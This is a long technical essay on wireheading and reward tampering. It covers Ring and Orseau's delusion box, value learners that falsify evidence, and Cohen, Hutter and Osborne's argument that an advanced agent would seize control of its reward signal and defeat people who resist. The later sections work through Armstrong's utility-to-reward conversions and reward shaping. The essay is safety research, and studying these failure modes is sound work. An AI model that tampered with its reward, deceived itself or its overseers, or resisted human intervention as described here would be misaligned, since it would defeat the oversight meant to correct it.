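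The reinforcement-learning agent's utility at each step is the reward it observes, between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where the second term assumes full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds when r̄ = 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to exceed this threshold.

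The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. Its utility is 1 at the step when its observations show that it has reached the goal and 0 at every other step, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal takes ten steps to reach in the inner environment, but the box can make the observations show success in two. Using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻², and reaching the goal itself is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%.

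The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to produce something easy to predict, such as the same observation forever.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible by some distant future step, so it looks for observations it can't predict. It learns nothing about the inner environment from a box that runs the agent's own program, so it doesn't use the box consistently.

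Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of them have full proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the version that has to learn the environment to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. This design is of little use to someone who wants the agent to do something other than learn.

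The goal-seeking agent matters most for comparing rewards with utilities. Its designer wrote the goal into a utility function and gave it no rewards, but the agent still uses the box because the function takes only observations as input.

In a second stage, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the environment can turn the reinforcement-learning agent into a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show 0. The agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. It can still watch for threats, because it falsifies only the reward and not the rest of the observation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the whole observation, so they cannot see threats.

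### Utilities over histories

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed agents that maximise a utility function over interaction histories, which contain the agent's actions as well as its observations. Such a function can give a low utility to any history in which the agent reprograms the box, even if its later observations look perfect.

Heinisch replaced the sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with a function of this kind. She points out that rewards are a special case, because a utility function can simply add up the rewards in the history. AIXI is therefore already a utility maximiser, with a utility function that depends only on the rewards in its input. Heinisch considers writing any other utility function both strictly harder and strictly safer than setting up rewards, because the designer has to recognise and describe in advance the patterns in the world that matter. *Value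 Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to a wider class of utility functions.

The safety depends on the description having no gaps. Suppose the function gives 0 to every history in which the agent sends the box a new program, but its designer forgot that the agent could persuade a visitor to send one. The agent then has the same reason to falsify its observations as before, and can do so through the visitor.

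Dewey also considered agents that start with a set of candidate utility functions instead of a finished one, and a rule that gives the probability of each candidate after each history. To compare actions, the agent evaluates every possible future history using the probabilities the rule would give after that history. The post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work.

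Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to "deliver at home" and 40% to "deliver at work". Delivering to the right place is worth 1, the longer trip to work subtracts 0.3, and looking at the owner's calendar first subtracts 0.1. Going straight home has an expected utility of 0.6. Checking the calendar and following it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78, so the drone has a reason to find out what its owner wants.

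Now suppose the drone can also write in the calendar, which again subtracts 0.1 from the utility. If its rule treats every entry as true, the drone can write "home" and deliver there for 0.9, which is more than it gets by checking honestly. If the rule treats an entry the drone wrote itself as no evidence about the owner, the same plan yields only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The incentive to cheat therefore depends on how well the designer wrote the rule for learning from evidence.

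In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Stuart Armstrong studied when agents that learn their values face this problem, and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same danger, that an agent could shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy.

### Utilities over a learned model

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) starts from his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. He evaluates his mental model of the dogs, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

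Hibbard's agent calculates the utility of a history in two steps. First, it finds the most probable model of the environment given its actions and observations, with a preference for short models. Second, it considers the hidden states that the environment may have gone through according to that model, and averages their utilities:

u(history) = sum over hidden states of P(hidden states | history, model) × u(history, hidden states)

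In one of his two examples, the environment contains a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The agent gets 1 whenever its action matches the position of the switch at the next step. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It can also use a delusion box to display any position it likes.

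| What the action has to match | Average utility if the agent watches the switch | Average utility if it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| The position it observes | 0.875 | 1 |
| The position in its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

With the first utility function, the agent sets the display to match its last action, so it is always right. With the second, which is Hibbard's, the agent keeps watching the switch. If it used the box, it would no longer know where the switch is, and its model predicts that its guesses would be right only half the time. In the other example, the agent has to match a variable that it can never observe directly. It still leaves the box alone, because it needs its observations of two other variables to work out the hidden one.

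Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove a general result. The argument also requires some randomness in the world. If the world is deterministic and the agent has already learned it perfectly, the agent gains nothing from further observations, so the utility function no longer gives it a reason to avoid the box.

Another difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must refer to things by description and the agent has to find what fits. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching.

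The agent may also match a description to the wrong thing. Even if it were right about everything in the world, it could match "John Smith is healthy" to an entry in his medical file, which it could then edit. Hibbard accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short summary of his proposal, that the agent needs an accurate model. He argues that an inaccurate model also causes serious failures much simpler than wireheading, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair reply about inaccurate models, but it doesn't address an agent that has an accurate model and still matches the description to the wrong part of it.

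### Utilities over programs

Hibbard's agent relies on its single best model. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) keeps all of AIXI's hypotheses. In AIXI's formula, each program that fits the history contributes the sum of the rewards it would produce, multiplied by the program's weight. Mennen replaced the sum of rewards with U(program, actions). The program and the actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never observes, so U is a utility function over worlds.

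Suppose the two programs from the AIXI example describe a robot that has drilled for gold. In the short program, which has probability 0.8, the ore is real, and in the long one it is fool's gold. Both programs produce the same observations. If U is 10 for real gold and 0 for fool's gold, the expected utility of drilling is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

In the comments on Mennen's post, Heinisch pointed out that every function of this kind can be converted into a utility function over histories. The designer gives each history the weighted average of U over all the programs that fit it. In the example, the history "drilled and saw something golden" gets 8. The agent then chooses exactly as before, because it could never tell the two programs apart. Mennen agreed, after correcting the weights in her formula. Mennen's version is easier to write, because the designer can judge how good a world is instead of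 a series of observations. But it adds no behaviour that a utility function over histories couldn't produce.

Heinisch also thought that the hard part remained, because the designer still has to specify which combinations of programs and actions involve a delusion box. She called this "still the same problem, just phrased differently." Mennen answered that AIXI already takes such cases into account. Its hypotheses include programs that reproduce another program's observations while something else happens in the background, and U can assign the two programs different values.

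A commenter on Heinisch's post raised a more basic objection, which applies to all of these proposals: an agent has only its sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility. This is true, but the agent can still value the two differently. If it considers covering its camera with a picture of a healthy garden, it can predict from what it knows now that this won't improve the garden, so a utility function over worlds assigns no extra value to the plan. The objection is stronger when someone else has covered the camera without the agent's knowledge, or when the agent can't tell which of two causes produced its evidence.

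Mennen's definition has a further problem if the agent can go on acting forever. Suppose that pressing a button for the first time at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5, pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, and pressing one step later is always better. An agent that follows the formula waits forever and gets 0. Mennen excludes such cases by requiring that, if a series of action sequences approaches an endless sequence, their utilities must approach its utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy, and the agent would have to settle for one whose utility is within a tiny margin of the upper limit.

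### The 2022 argument about advanced agents

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, returned to agents that must learn their goal from the rewards they receive. Suppose a machine displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the display and sends the number to the agent as its reward. Past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: that the reward depends on the number on the display, and that it depends on the number the camera sees.

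The argument has five steps, and each needs an assumption.

1. The agent thinks of both hypotheses. This assumes that it is at least as good as a human at coming up with explanations of its environment.
2. It takes the camera hypothesis seriously. This assumes that it has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
3. It tests them, for example by briefly holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. This assumes that the agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally, and that the test is cheap.
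4. The card earns it a reward of 1, so it looks for a lasting way to control the signal. This assumes that there is such a way, which is more plausible the more kinds of action the agent can take.
5. People try to stop it and fail. This assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The third step holds even if the agent finds the camera hypothesis unlikely. Suppose the agent gives it a 10% chance, expects a reward of 0.6 per time step from the honest display, and has 1,000 time steps left. Testing the hypothesis loses the agent at most 1 unit of reward. If the hypothesis is true, controlling the camera adds 0.4 per time step, or about 400 in total, so the expected gain is about 40.

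Designers cannot remove the ambiguity by providing more rewards either. Each reward they send to show that they are satisfied fits both hypotheses, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is for the reward to be sent. In an article for The Decoder, they argue that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The reasoning resembles Ring and Orseau's second stage, because once the signal is at its maximum, the agent can gain only by making its control of the signal more secure.

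Some replies deny one of the assumptions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the fourth doesn't hold for simple systems that can take only a few kinds of action. It could also fail for a more capable system with restricted access to the outside world, though this would make the system less useful. The second assumption, which rules out a preference for the intended hypothesis, is also open to doubt. Hibbard's descriptions are meant to give an agent that preference, but nobody has shown how to do this for a large learned model.

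Cohen and colleagues themselves discuss five approaches that might avoid the outcome, along with their main concerns about each:

- myopia, in which the agent plans only a short way ahead, so that a long effort to seize the signal doesn't pay;
- imitation learning, in which it copies human behaviour instead of maximising rewards;
- quantilization, in which it picks at random from the better options of some trusted source instead of searching for the very best one;
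- risk aversion, which makes it avoid plans that could turn out badly;
- inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers what people want from how they act.

Another reply is that the argument may not describe real systems. The argument concerns an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and plans to get more of it. A neural network trained with rewards might do neither, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making most of them try to have as many children as possible. Cohen discusses both points in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Most of the evidence about trained networks comes from later years.

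### Where the number comes from

Having a utility function over states of the world isn't enough to prevent wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows this with two such functions, where each state includes any delusion the agent has set up. One function depends only on the rest of the state, so the agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. The other assigns each state the reward the agent would observe there. This gives the agent a direct incentive to deceive itself, because the function is highest when a delusion fixes the observed reward at 1.

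Heinisch found a similar difference between agents whose utility functions can change. Suppose an agent's function is stored in memory, and someone offers to replace it with one that always gives the maximum utility of 1. By its present function, the agent would lose 0.5 by accepting, and would get 0.6 at each of the next ten steps by declining. An agent that adds up the utility its stored function will give at each step accepts, because it gains 10 × 0.4 = 4 and loses only 0.5. An agent that judges the whole future by its present function has no such reason to accept, because it gives the later values of 1 no weight.

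Hibbard proved a result of the second kind. His agent never chooses to change its utility function, as long as the discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or rewrite the agent's program, and the agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

These cases suggest that the important difference is where the number comes from. It can be a signal that the agent will receive later and may be able to influence, or the agent can calculate it from its predictions, using the utility function it has now. An agent could also use its present utility function to calculate a reward for every step, then add the rewards up. If these rewards led it to the same choices as the original utility maximiser, it would be a reward maximiser in form but would have no more reason to tamper. It remained an open question whether every utility function over histories can be divided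 into rewards in this way.

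## 2018: converting between utility and reward when the last step is known

Stuart Armstrong answered part of this question in his post *Utility versus Reward function* (2018). He asked because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a research group in Berkeley) and similar AI safety groups had mostly developed their theory for agents with utility functions, while reinforcement learning uses reward functions. If these are different objects, the theory might not apply to agents trained with rewards.

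Armstrong compares history-based rewards, which the agent collects as it goes, with utilities over worlds. The agent never collects utility, and its actions only make some worlds more probable than others.

Armstrong also assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly after every observation and is logically omniscient, meaning it immediately knows everything that follows from what it knows. For the results in this section, the agent also knows that it will take exactly n steps, and its rewards add up without discounting.

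### From rewards to a utility function

This direction is easy. Like Heinisch, Armstrong adds up the rewards in the history, and he gives every world with that history the total as its utility. Suppose the agent has already taken some of its steps. For any policy it might follow from there:

expected utility = rewards already received + expected future rewards

The agent can't change the rewards it has already received, so the policy that maximizes expected utility also maximizes expected future reward.

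For example, suppose an agent has received rewards of 2 and 5 and has one step left. It can take a certain reward of 4, or a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The expected future rewards are 4 and 3. The expected utilities, which include the 7 already received, are 11 and 10. The certain reward is better by 1 under either measure.

Other utility functions would do equally well because, as Armstrong notes, only the average over the worlds with the same history matters.

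### From a utility function to rewards

The other direction is harder because an unfinished history doesn't have a utility yet. Armstrong's solution is to fix a reference policy and calculate the expected utility if the agent followed this policy from now on. The reward for each step is the change in that number:

reward for a step = expected utility after the step − expected utility before it

Both expectations assume the reference policy for all remaining steps. Armstrong leaves out the subtraction for the first step. The agent doesn't have to follow the reference policy, which is used only to assign values to unfinished histories.

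We can check that these rewards add up to the right total in a three-step task, where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the expected utilities after each step.

1. The rewards are v₁, then v₂ − v₁, then v₃ − v₂.
2. In the sum, v₁ and v₂ cancel, so only v₃ remains.
3. After the last step the agent has no actions left, so v₃ no longer depends on any policy. It is the average utility of the worlds with that history.
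4. Suppose the agent has taken one step and is comparing policies for the other two. The remaining rewards add up to v₃ − v₁. Since v₁ is already fixed, the policy that maximises the expected sum also maximises expected utility.

The same cancellation works for any number of steps. For example, suppose an agent chooses a or b twice and makes no informative observations. The utilities are U(aa) = 3, U(ab) = 0, U(ba) = 1 and U(bb) = 2.

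If the reference policy is "always b", choosing a first leads to ab, which is worth 0, and choosing b first leads to bb, which is worth 2. The first-step rewards are therefore 0 for a and 2 for b. If the reference policy is "always a", they are U(aa) = 3 for a and U(ba) = 1 for b.

| Actions | Utility | Rewards with "always b" as reference | Rewards with "always a" as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
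| aa | 3 | 0, then 3 | 3, then 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0, then 0 | 3, then −3 |
| ba | 1 | 2, then −1 | 1, then 0 |
| bb | 2 | 2, then 0 | 1, then 1 |

The two rewards in each cell add up to the utility in that row, so an agent that plans both steps chooses aa under either reference policy. But under the "always b" rewards, an agent that looks only one step ahead starts with b, because its first reward is 2 and a's is 0. It then chooses b again and ends with a utility of 2. Under the "always a" rewards, the same agent starts with a and ends with a utility of 3.

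A reference policy that chooses by a fair coin toss at each step gives a third set of rewards. Both first choices then earn 1.5, so the short-sighted agent has no reason to prefer either.

Bowling and colleagues describe a similar conversion that needs no reference policy, because their utility function gives a number to every finite history. The reward for a step is the utility after the step minus the utility before it. This suits a designer who can judge an unfinished history by itself. If the utility depends on the final outcome, as in the example with a and b, the designer has to make some assumption about the remaining steps.

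### The conversion as reward shaping

Armstrong's post doesn't mention potential-based shaping, but his construction is a case of it. The derivation starts with the simplest possible conversion, which is to give the agent no reward until the last step and then a single reward equal to the utility of the complete history. (If several worlds share that history, the reward is their average utility.)

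Now let the potential of each unfinished history be its expected utility under the reference policy, and let complete histories have a potential of 0. With γ = 1, shaping adds the new potential and subtracts the old one at every step:

1. At a step in the middle, the agent receives v(new history) − v(old history), which is Armstrong's reward.
2. At the last step, it receives the final payment U, plus 0, minus v(old history). This is also Armstrong's reward, because v of a complete history is U.
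3. At the first step, shaping subtracts the potential of the empty history and Armstrong doesn't. His rewards are therefore higher by one constant, the value of the reference policy at the start.

In the example with "always b", the potential of the empty history is U(bb) = 2. Shaping gives −2 for starting with a and 0 for starting with b, and adding 2 to each gives Armstrong's 0 and 2.

The shaping theorem implies that the choice of reference policy can't change which policy is best. The potential doesn't have to come from a policy, since any number for each unfinished history would do. Armstrong makes the same point by noting that a designer can add reward at one step and subtract it at a later one. Every way of dividing U into rewards is shaping of this kind, like the division of one reward among the three words of an answer.

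With a reference policy, however, the expected reward for an action is the action's advantage under that policy, apart from the constant in the first step. The advantage is the expected utility of taking the action and then following the policy, minus the expected utility of following the policy straight away.

If the reference policy is the best policy from every history, no action has a positive advantage and the best actions have an advantage of 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate expected reward is then optimal. In the example, the best policy continues aa after a and bb after b, so the first-step rewards are 3 for a and 2 for b, and the agent correctly starts with a.

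The prospecting robot shows how this works with chance events. Let its four returns be the utilities: 2 for digging, −1 for slipping, 8 for drilling on the ridge and 2.6 for scanning there. The best policy, climbing and drilling, has a value of 6.2. Leaving out the first-step constant, the rewards are:

- 2 − 6.2 = −4.2 for digging;
- 8 − 6.2 = 1.8 for climbing and reaching the ridge, or −1 − 6.2 = −7.2 for climbing and slipping;
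- 0 for drilling and 2.6 − 8 = −5.4 for scanning.

Climbing earns 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 7.2 = 0 on average, so a robot that looks one step ahead climbs and then drills. With its original rewards, it would have dug, because digging earned 2 and climbing earned −1. The reward after a single climb still depends partly on luck, though, so a robot that slips gets −7.2 even though it made the right decision.

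The short-sighted agent does at least as well as its reference policy, even if that policy is poor. At any history, the advantages average to zero under the reference policy's own probabilities, so the best action has an advantage of zero or more, and the agent always takes that action. With "always b" as the reference, the agent got 2, the same as "always b" gets.

### Reference policies in machine learning

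Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, reached nearly the same formula while working on delayed rewards. Their example is a watch repairer who pays for delivery after each repair. Suppose a repair costs about 60 and the delivery about 15. If the repairer adds the average delivery cost to the cost of each repair, the expected later cost is zero, and averaging past repairs is enough to tell whether the work is worthwhile.

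They proved that the expected future reward is zero in this way only if the average reward for each step is the difference between two successive Q-values. In practice, they train a network to predict the final return from the steps so far, and reward each step with the change in the prediction. A poor network can slow learning, but it leaves the optimal policies unchanged because the total reward for each episode stays the same. Their method improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most of all in games with delayed rewards.

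Arjona-Medina and colleagues contrast this with potential-based shaping, which they say can't make the expected future rewards zero because it keeps the original reward. This is right for the usual potentials, but not for a potential equal to the expected final reward. With that potential, the agent still receives the final reward, but the last shaping term subtracts what the agent has already received.

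The choice of reference policy also matters for training language models to solve mathematical problems. In *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), the history is the problem plus the solution steps written so far. The reference policy is a separate model, the "prover", and the reward for a step is how much that step changes the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer from there.

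Setlur and colleagues found that neither a very weak nor a very strong prover is much use. A very weak prover's chance of success stays close to 0 whatever step it starts from, while a very strong one succeeds from almost any step, even a useless one that only restates the question. This is consistent with the result about the best policy as reference, because restating the question is harmless for a solver that will go on to finish the problem, but the model in training may not be such a solver. The most useful provers are those whose chance of success varies between the steps this model tends to write, and some of them are weaker than the model itself.

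The change in the chance of success is also more informative than the chance itself. In one of their examples, one step lowers the chance by 0.05 in a promising attempt, while another raises it by 0.20 in a less promising one. A search that ranks the resulting attempts by chance of success keeps the harmful step.

Shaping leaves the exact advantages unchanged, but the prover still affects learning here because Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its eventual success and its own progress, but not with the progress of later steps. If they included the later steps, the progress terms would telescope and the prover would drop out of the average update. Their method therefore isn't strictly potential-based shaping, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover it. In their experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, it needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training on final answers alone and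 was over 6% more accurate.

### When the estimates are wrong

Armstrong says his equivalences need exact expected values, so he claims them only for logically omniscient agents. The requirement is weaker for a utility function over complete histories, because the earlier estimates cancel whether they are right or wrong, and the last one is exact since the history is complete.

Real estimates are inexact. For example, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score of a partial solution as the chance that the final answer will be correct, and learns it from a limited number of sampled continuations. Suppose the true chance rises from 0.4 to 0.5 after a step, but 6 of 8 sampled continuations happen to succeed, so the estimate is 0.75. If each step's reward is the change in the score, this step earns 0.35 instead of 0.10. The next step's reward cancels the extra 0.25, because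 the trainer subtracts 0.75 instead of 0.5.

This works only if the trainer subtracts the same number it added. If it recalculates the estimate in between and subtracts 0.5, the solution keeps the extra 0.25 in its total. An agent that isn't logically omniscient can cause the same error just by thinking longer about an old history, unless it stores its earlier estimate.

With a utility function over worlds, the last estimate can also be wrong. If real gold is worth 10 and fool's gold is worth 0, a robot whose gold has a 0.3 probability of being real should get 3 for drilling. If the robot estimates that probability as 0.8, it gets 8 instead, and no later step corrects the error. It therefore matters who makes the last estimate and from what information.

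### Who calculates the reward

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent used the delusion box because its reward was part of its observations. An agent that uses correct probabilities to convert its own utility function into rewards has no incentive to use the box.

Suppose a gardening agent's utility is 1 if the garden is healthy and 0 if it isn't. The agent correctly assigns a probability of 0.3 to the garden being healthy. It can look through its camera or cover the camera with a picture of a healthy garden.

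- If it looks, it sees a healthy garden with probability 0.3 and its estimate rises to 1, for a reward of 0.7. Otherwise its estimate falls to 0, for a reward of −0.3. On average it gets 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.
- If it covers the camera, it is certain to see a healthy garden. But its history includes the act of covering the camera, so the picture is no evidence. Its estimate stays at 0.3 and its reward is 0.

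No way of arranging the evidence does better, because the average of an agent's probabilities after seeing the evidence must equal its probability beforehand. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay named after this rule, gives witch trials as an example of a violation. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took this as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had prevented her from leaving. A correct reasoner who would suspect her more if she fled must suspect her less if she stays.

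Looking can still give a higher expected utility than covering the camera, because the agent can act on what it learns. Suppose watering saves half of all ailing gardens but ruins healthy ones. An agent that looks first, and waters only if necessary, gets an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. An agent that covers its camera can get at most 0.35, by watering without looking.

Now suppose a separate device calculates the reward from the camera image alone and gives a reward of 1 whenever the image shows a healthy garden. Covering the camera raises the expected reward from 0.3 to 1. It helps a little if the device accounts for fake images. If it assigns a 10% chance to the image being fake, an image of a healthy garden raises its estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81.

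| What calculates the reward | Expected total if the agent looks | Expected total if it covers the camera |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, with correct probabilities | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A device that trusts the image | 0.3 | 1 |
| A device that allows a 10% chance of a fake | 0.24 | 0.81 |

Rewarding the agent with changes in the device's estimate wouldn't remove the incentive. The changes still telescope, but they sum to the device's last estimate instead of the agent's. The incentive arises because the agent's estimate accounts for what it did to the camera and the device's doesn't.

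*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about separate observations. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason not to tamper with the camera, because it would blind itself. It loses that reason if it and the reward function have separate cameras.

One solution in that paper, from Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's own beliefs. The reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. If one version of the agent's model stores 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. Another solution is a reward function that reads the complete history and gives reward only as long as the agent has done exactly what the designer intended. This shows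 that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but a designer who could write that reward function might as well program the policy directly.

An agent's future self can take the place of the device. In the comments on *Utility versus Reward function*, a reader imagined an agent that could reach a better world only by killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. The reader worried that the agent would do this and then erase its memory of the past. The reply was that this works only for an agent that wants to "maximise your belief in what the expected value of U is", and that such an agent could not be fixed anyway, because it could edit its memory to believe that U was at its maximum.

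Suppose the first world is worth 5, the second is worth 8 to an agent that has always been there, and getting there by killing everyone is worth −10. An agent that maximises expected utility values the plan at −10, using what it knows now. An agent that maximises its future belief values it at 8. The reader then asked how the utility function could assign different values to the two routes to the second world if nobody remembered them. The answer was that it can depend on the world's actual history instead of the agent's memory of it.

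In Armstrong's theorems, these two agents make the same choices. The expected total reward is the average of the agent's final utility estimates, which equals the expected utility if the agent reasons perfectly and has a true record of its history. The agents differ only if the record can be false, which his definitions rule out.

The argument also assumes that the agent can't affect what its utility function is. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that are still learning their goal. Its "reward functions" give numbers to complete histories, so they are utility functions in the terms used here. In the paper's main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker's goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will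 say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father only 1.

Requiring the agent's actions to leave the expected goal unchanged isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues show this with an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal but not the colour, so that the other colour should win. The goal is still equally likely to be "white wins" or "black wins", so the expected goal is the same, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier. They therefore propose a stricter condition, that the goal should depend only on facts about the environment that the agent learns about but can't influence.

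### When each form is useful

Armstrong suggests that a utility function is most useful when the designer knows the ideal final outcomes and needs an agent that can reach them, and a reward function when the designer knows the best local moves but not necessarily the best outcomes.

Developers of reasoning models face a similar choice. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards for the final answer are easy to collect wherever a program can check it, as in mathematics and coding, but developers can't tell from them which step caused a failure. They can find that step by rewarding individual steps, but those rewards are harder to collect and easier to exploit if the designer has specified them badly.

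The designer still faces this choice when using Armstrong's conversion. A designer who knows only the utility of each outcome can always give it as a reward at the end, which is already a valid reward function. To turn it into helpful rewards for each step, the designer needs good estimates of how every unfinished history will turn out, and making these takes much the same knowledge as judging the local moves.

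## 2018: why the conversion is only partial when there is no last step

Armstrong's conversion from utility to reward relies on the agent taking a last step, after which the utility of its history no longer depends on anything it does. An agent that can act forever never reaches that point. In the same post, Armstrong proved that every bounded, discounted reward function still has an equivalent utility function in this case, but his proof that a utility function has an equivalent reward function needs an extra condition on the utility function.

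### From discounted rewards to a utility function

A reward function is bounded if every reward lies between −l and l for some number l. We can define the utility of an endless history as its return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, as long as this sum always exists and leads to the same choices as the rewards.

1. The rewards after step k change the sum by at most l(γ^k + γ^(k+1) + …) = l·γ^k/(1 − γ). This shrinks to zero as k grows, so the sum settles on a definite number between −l/(1 − γ) and l/(1 − γ). The utility function is therefore bounded too.
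2. The same limit on late rewards applies to every history, so it applies to averages over histories. A policy's expected utility is therefore the number that its expected discounted rewards over the first k steps approach.
3. After m steps, the agent's expected utility is the discounted sum of the rewards it has received, plus γ^m times its expected return from here on. The first part is fixed, as in the case with a last step, and γ^m is positive, so the same policy maximises expected utility and expected return.

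For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose the agent has received rewards of 2 and then 5, for a discounted total of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. One policy has an expected future return of 20 and another has 30. Their expected utilities are 6.5 + 0.81 × 20 = 22.7 and 6.5 + 0.81 × 30 = 30.8, so the second policy still ranks higher.

Without the bound, the sum may not exist. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the reward at step m is (10/9)^(m−1), each discounted reward is 1 and the total grows without limit.

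### From a utility function to discounted rewards

For the other direction, Armstrong again uses a reference policy. Let v_m be the expected utility after m steps if the agent follows the reference policy from then on. The return multiplies the reward at step m by γ^(m−1), so the designer has to divide by that factor in advance:

reward at step m = γ^−(m−1) × (v_m − v_(m−1))

The first reward is v₁, with nothing subtracted, as in the case with a last step.

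(The post has γ^−m for every step after the first. This makes all the later rewards too large by a factor of 1/γ compared with the first one, which can change the first choice. With γ = 0.9, the rewards add up to (final utility − 0.1 × v₁)/0.9. An action with v₁ = 0 that leads to a utility of 1 would then score 1.11, and one with v₁ = 1 that leads to 1.05 would score only 1.06. The exponent −(m−1) removes the problem.)

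The discounted rewards of the first n steps add up to v_n. If n is the last step, v_n is the utility of the history. Without a last step, v_n is an expected utility, calculated as if the agent will switch to the reference policy after step n, however large n is. Armstrong therefore requires the effect of this switch to shrink to zero as n grows. He says that a utility function "asymptotically ignores the future" if there is a function f(m) that tends to zero as m grows, such that after any history of m steps, the expected utilities of any two policies differ by less than f(m).

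The proof then has four steps:

1. Let the agent follow some policy π. Its discounted rewards over the first n steps add up to v_n.
2. The average of v_n over the histories that π can produce is the expected utility of following π for n steps and the reference policy afterwards.
3. By the condition, this differs from the expected utility of following π forever by less than f(n). This is the only place where the proof uses the condition.
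4. As n grows, f(n) shrinks to zero. The expected return of π is therefore exactly its expected utility.

If the agent starts from a history of m steps instead, its expected future return is γ^−m times the difference between the expected utilities of π and the reference policy. Both γ^−m and the reference policy's expected utility are the same for every π, so ranking policies by expected return gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility.

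Suppose an agent chooses a or b at every step, and choosing a at step i adds 0.5^i to the utility. "Always a" has a utility of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. With "always b" as the reference policy, v_n for an agent that has chosen only a is 1 − 0.5^n. After 10 steps the rewards add up to about 0.999, and the rewards from all later steps bring the total to 1.

This conversion is also potential-based shaping, applied to a reward that is 0 everywhere, with γ^−m·v_m as the potential of a history of m steps. The 1999 theorem needs a bounded potential so that the leftover term γ^T·Φ vanishes as T grows. Here that term is v_T, which supplies the entire utility.

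### Armstrong's counterexample

Armstrong gives a utility function for which this conversion fails. The agent again chooses a or b at every step, and the utility is 1 if it never chooses b and 0 otherwise. The reference policy is "always b".

After any finite history, the reference policy would choose b at the next step, so the expected utility is 0. Every v_m and every reward is therefore 0. Under these rewards all policies are equally good, although "always a" has a utility of 1. The condition also fails, because after a million steps of a, the choice between a and b still makes a difference of 1.

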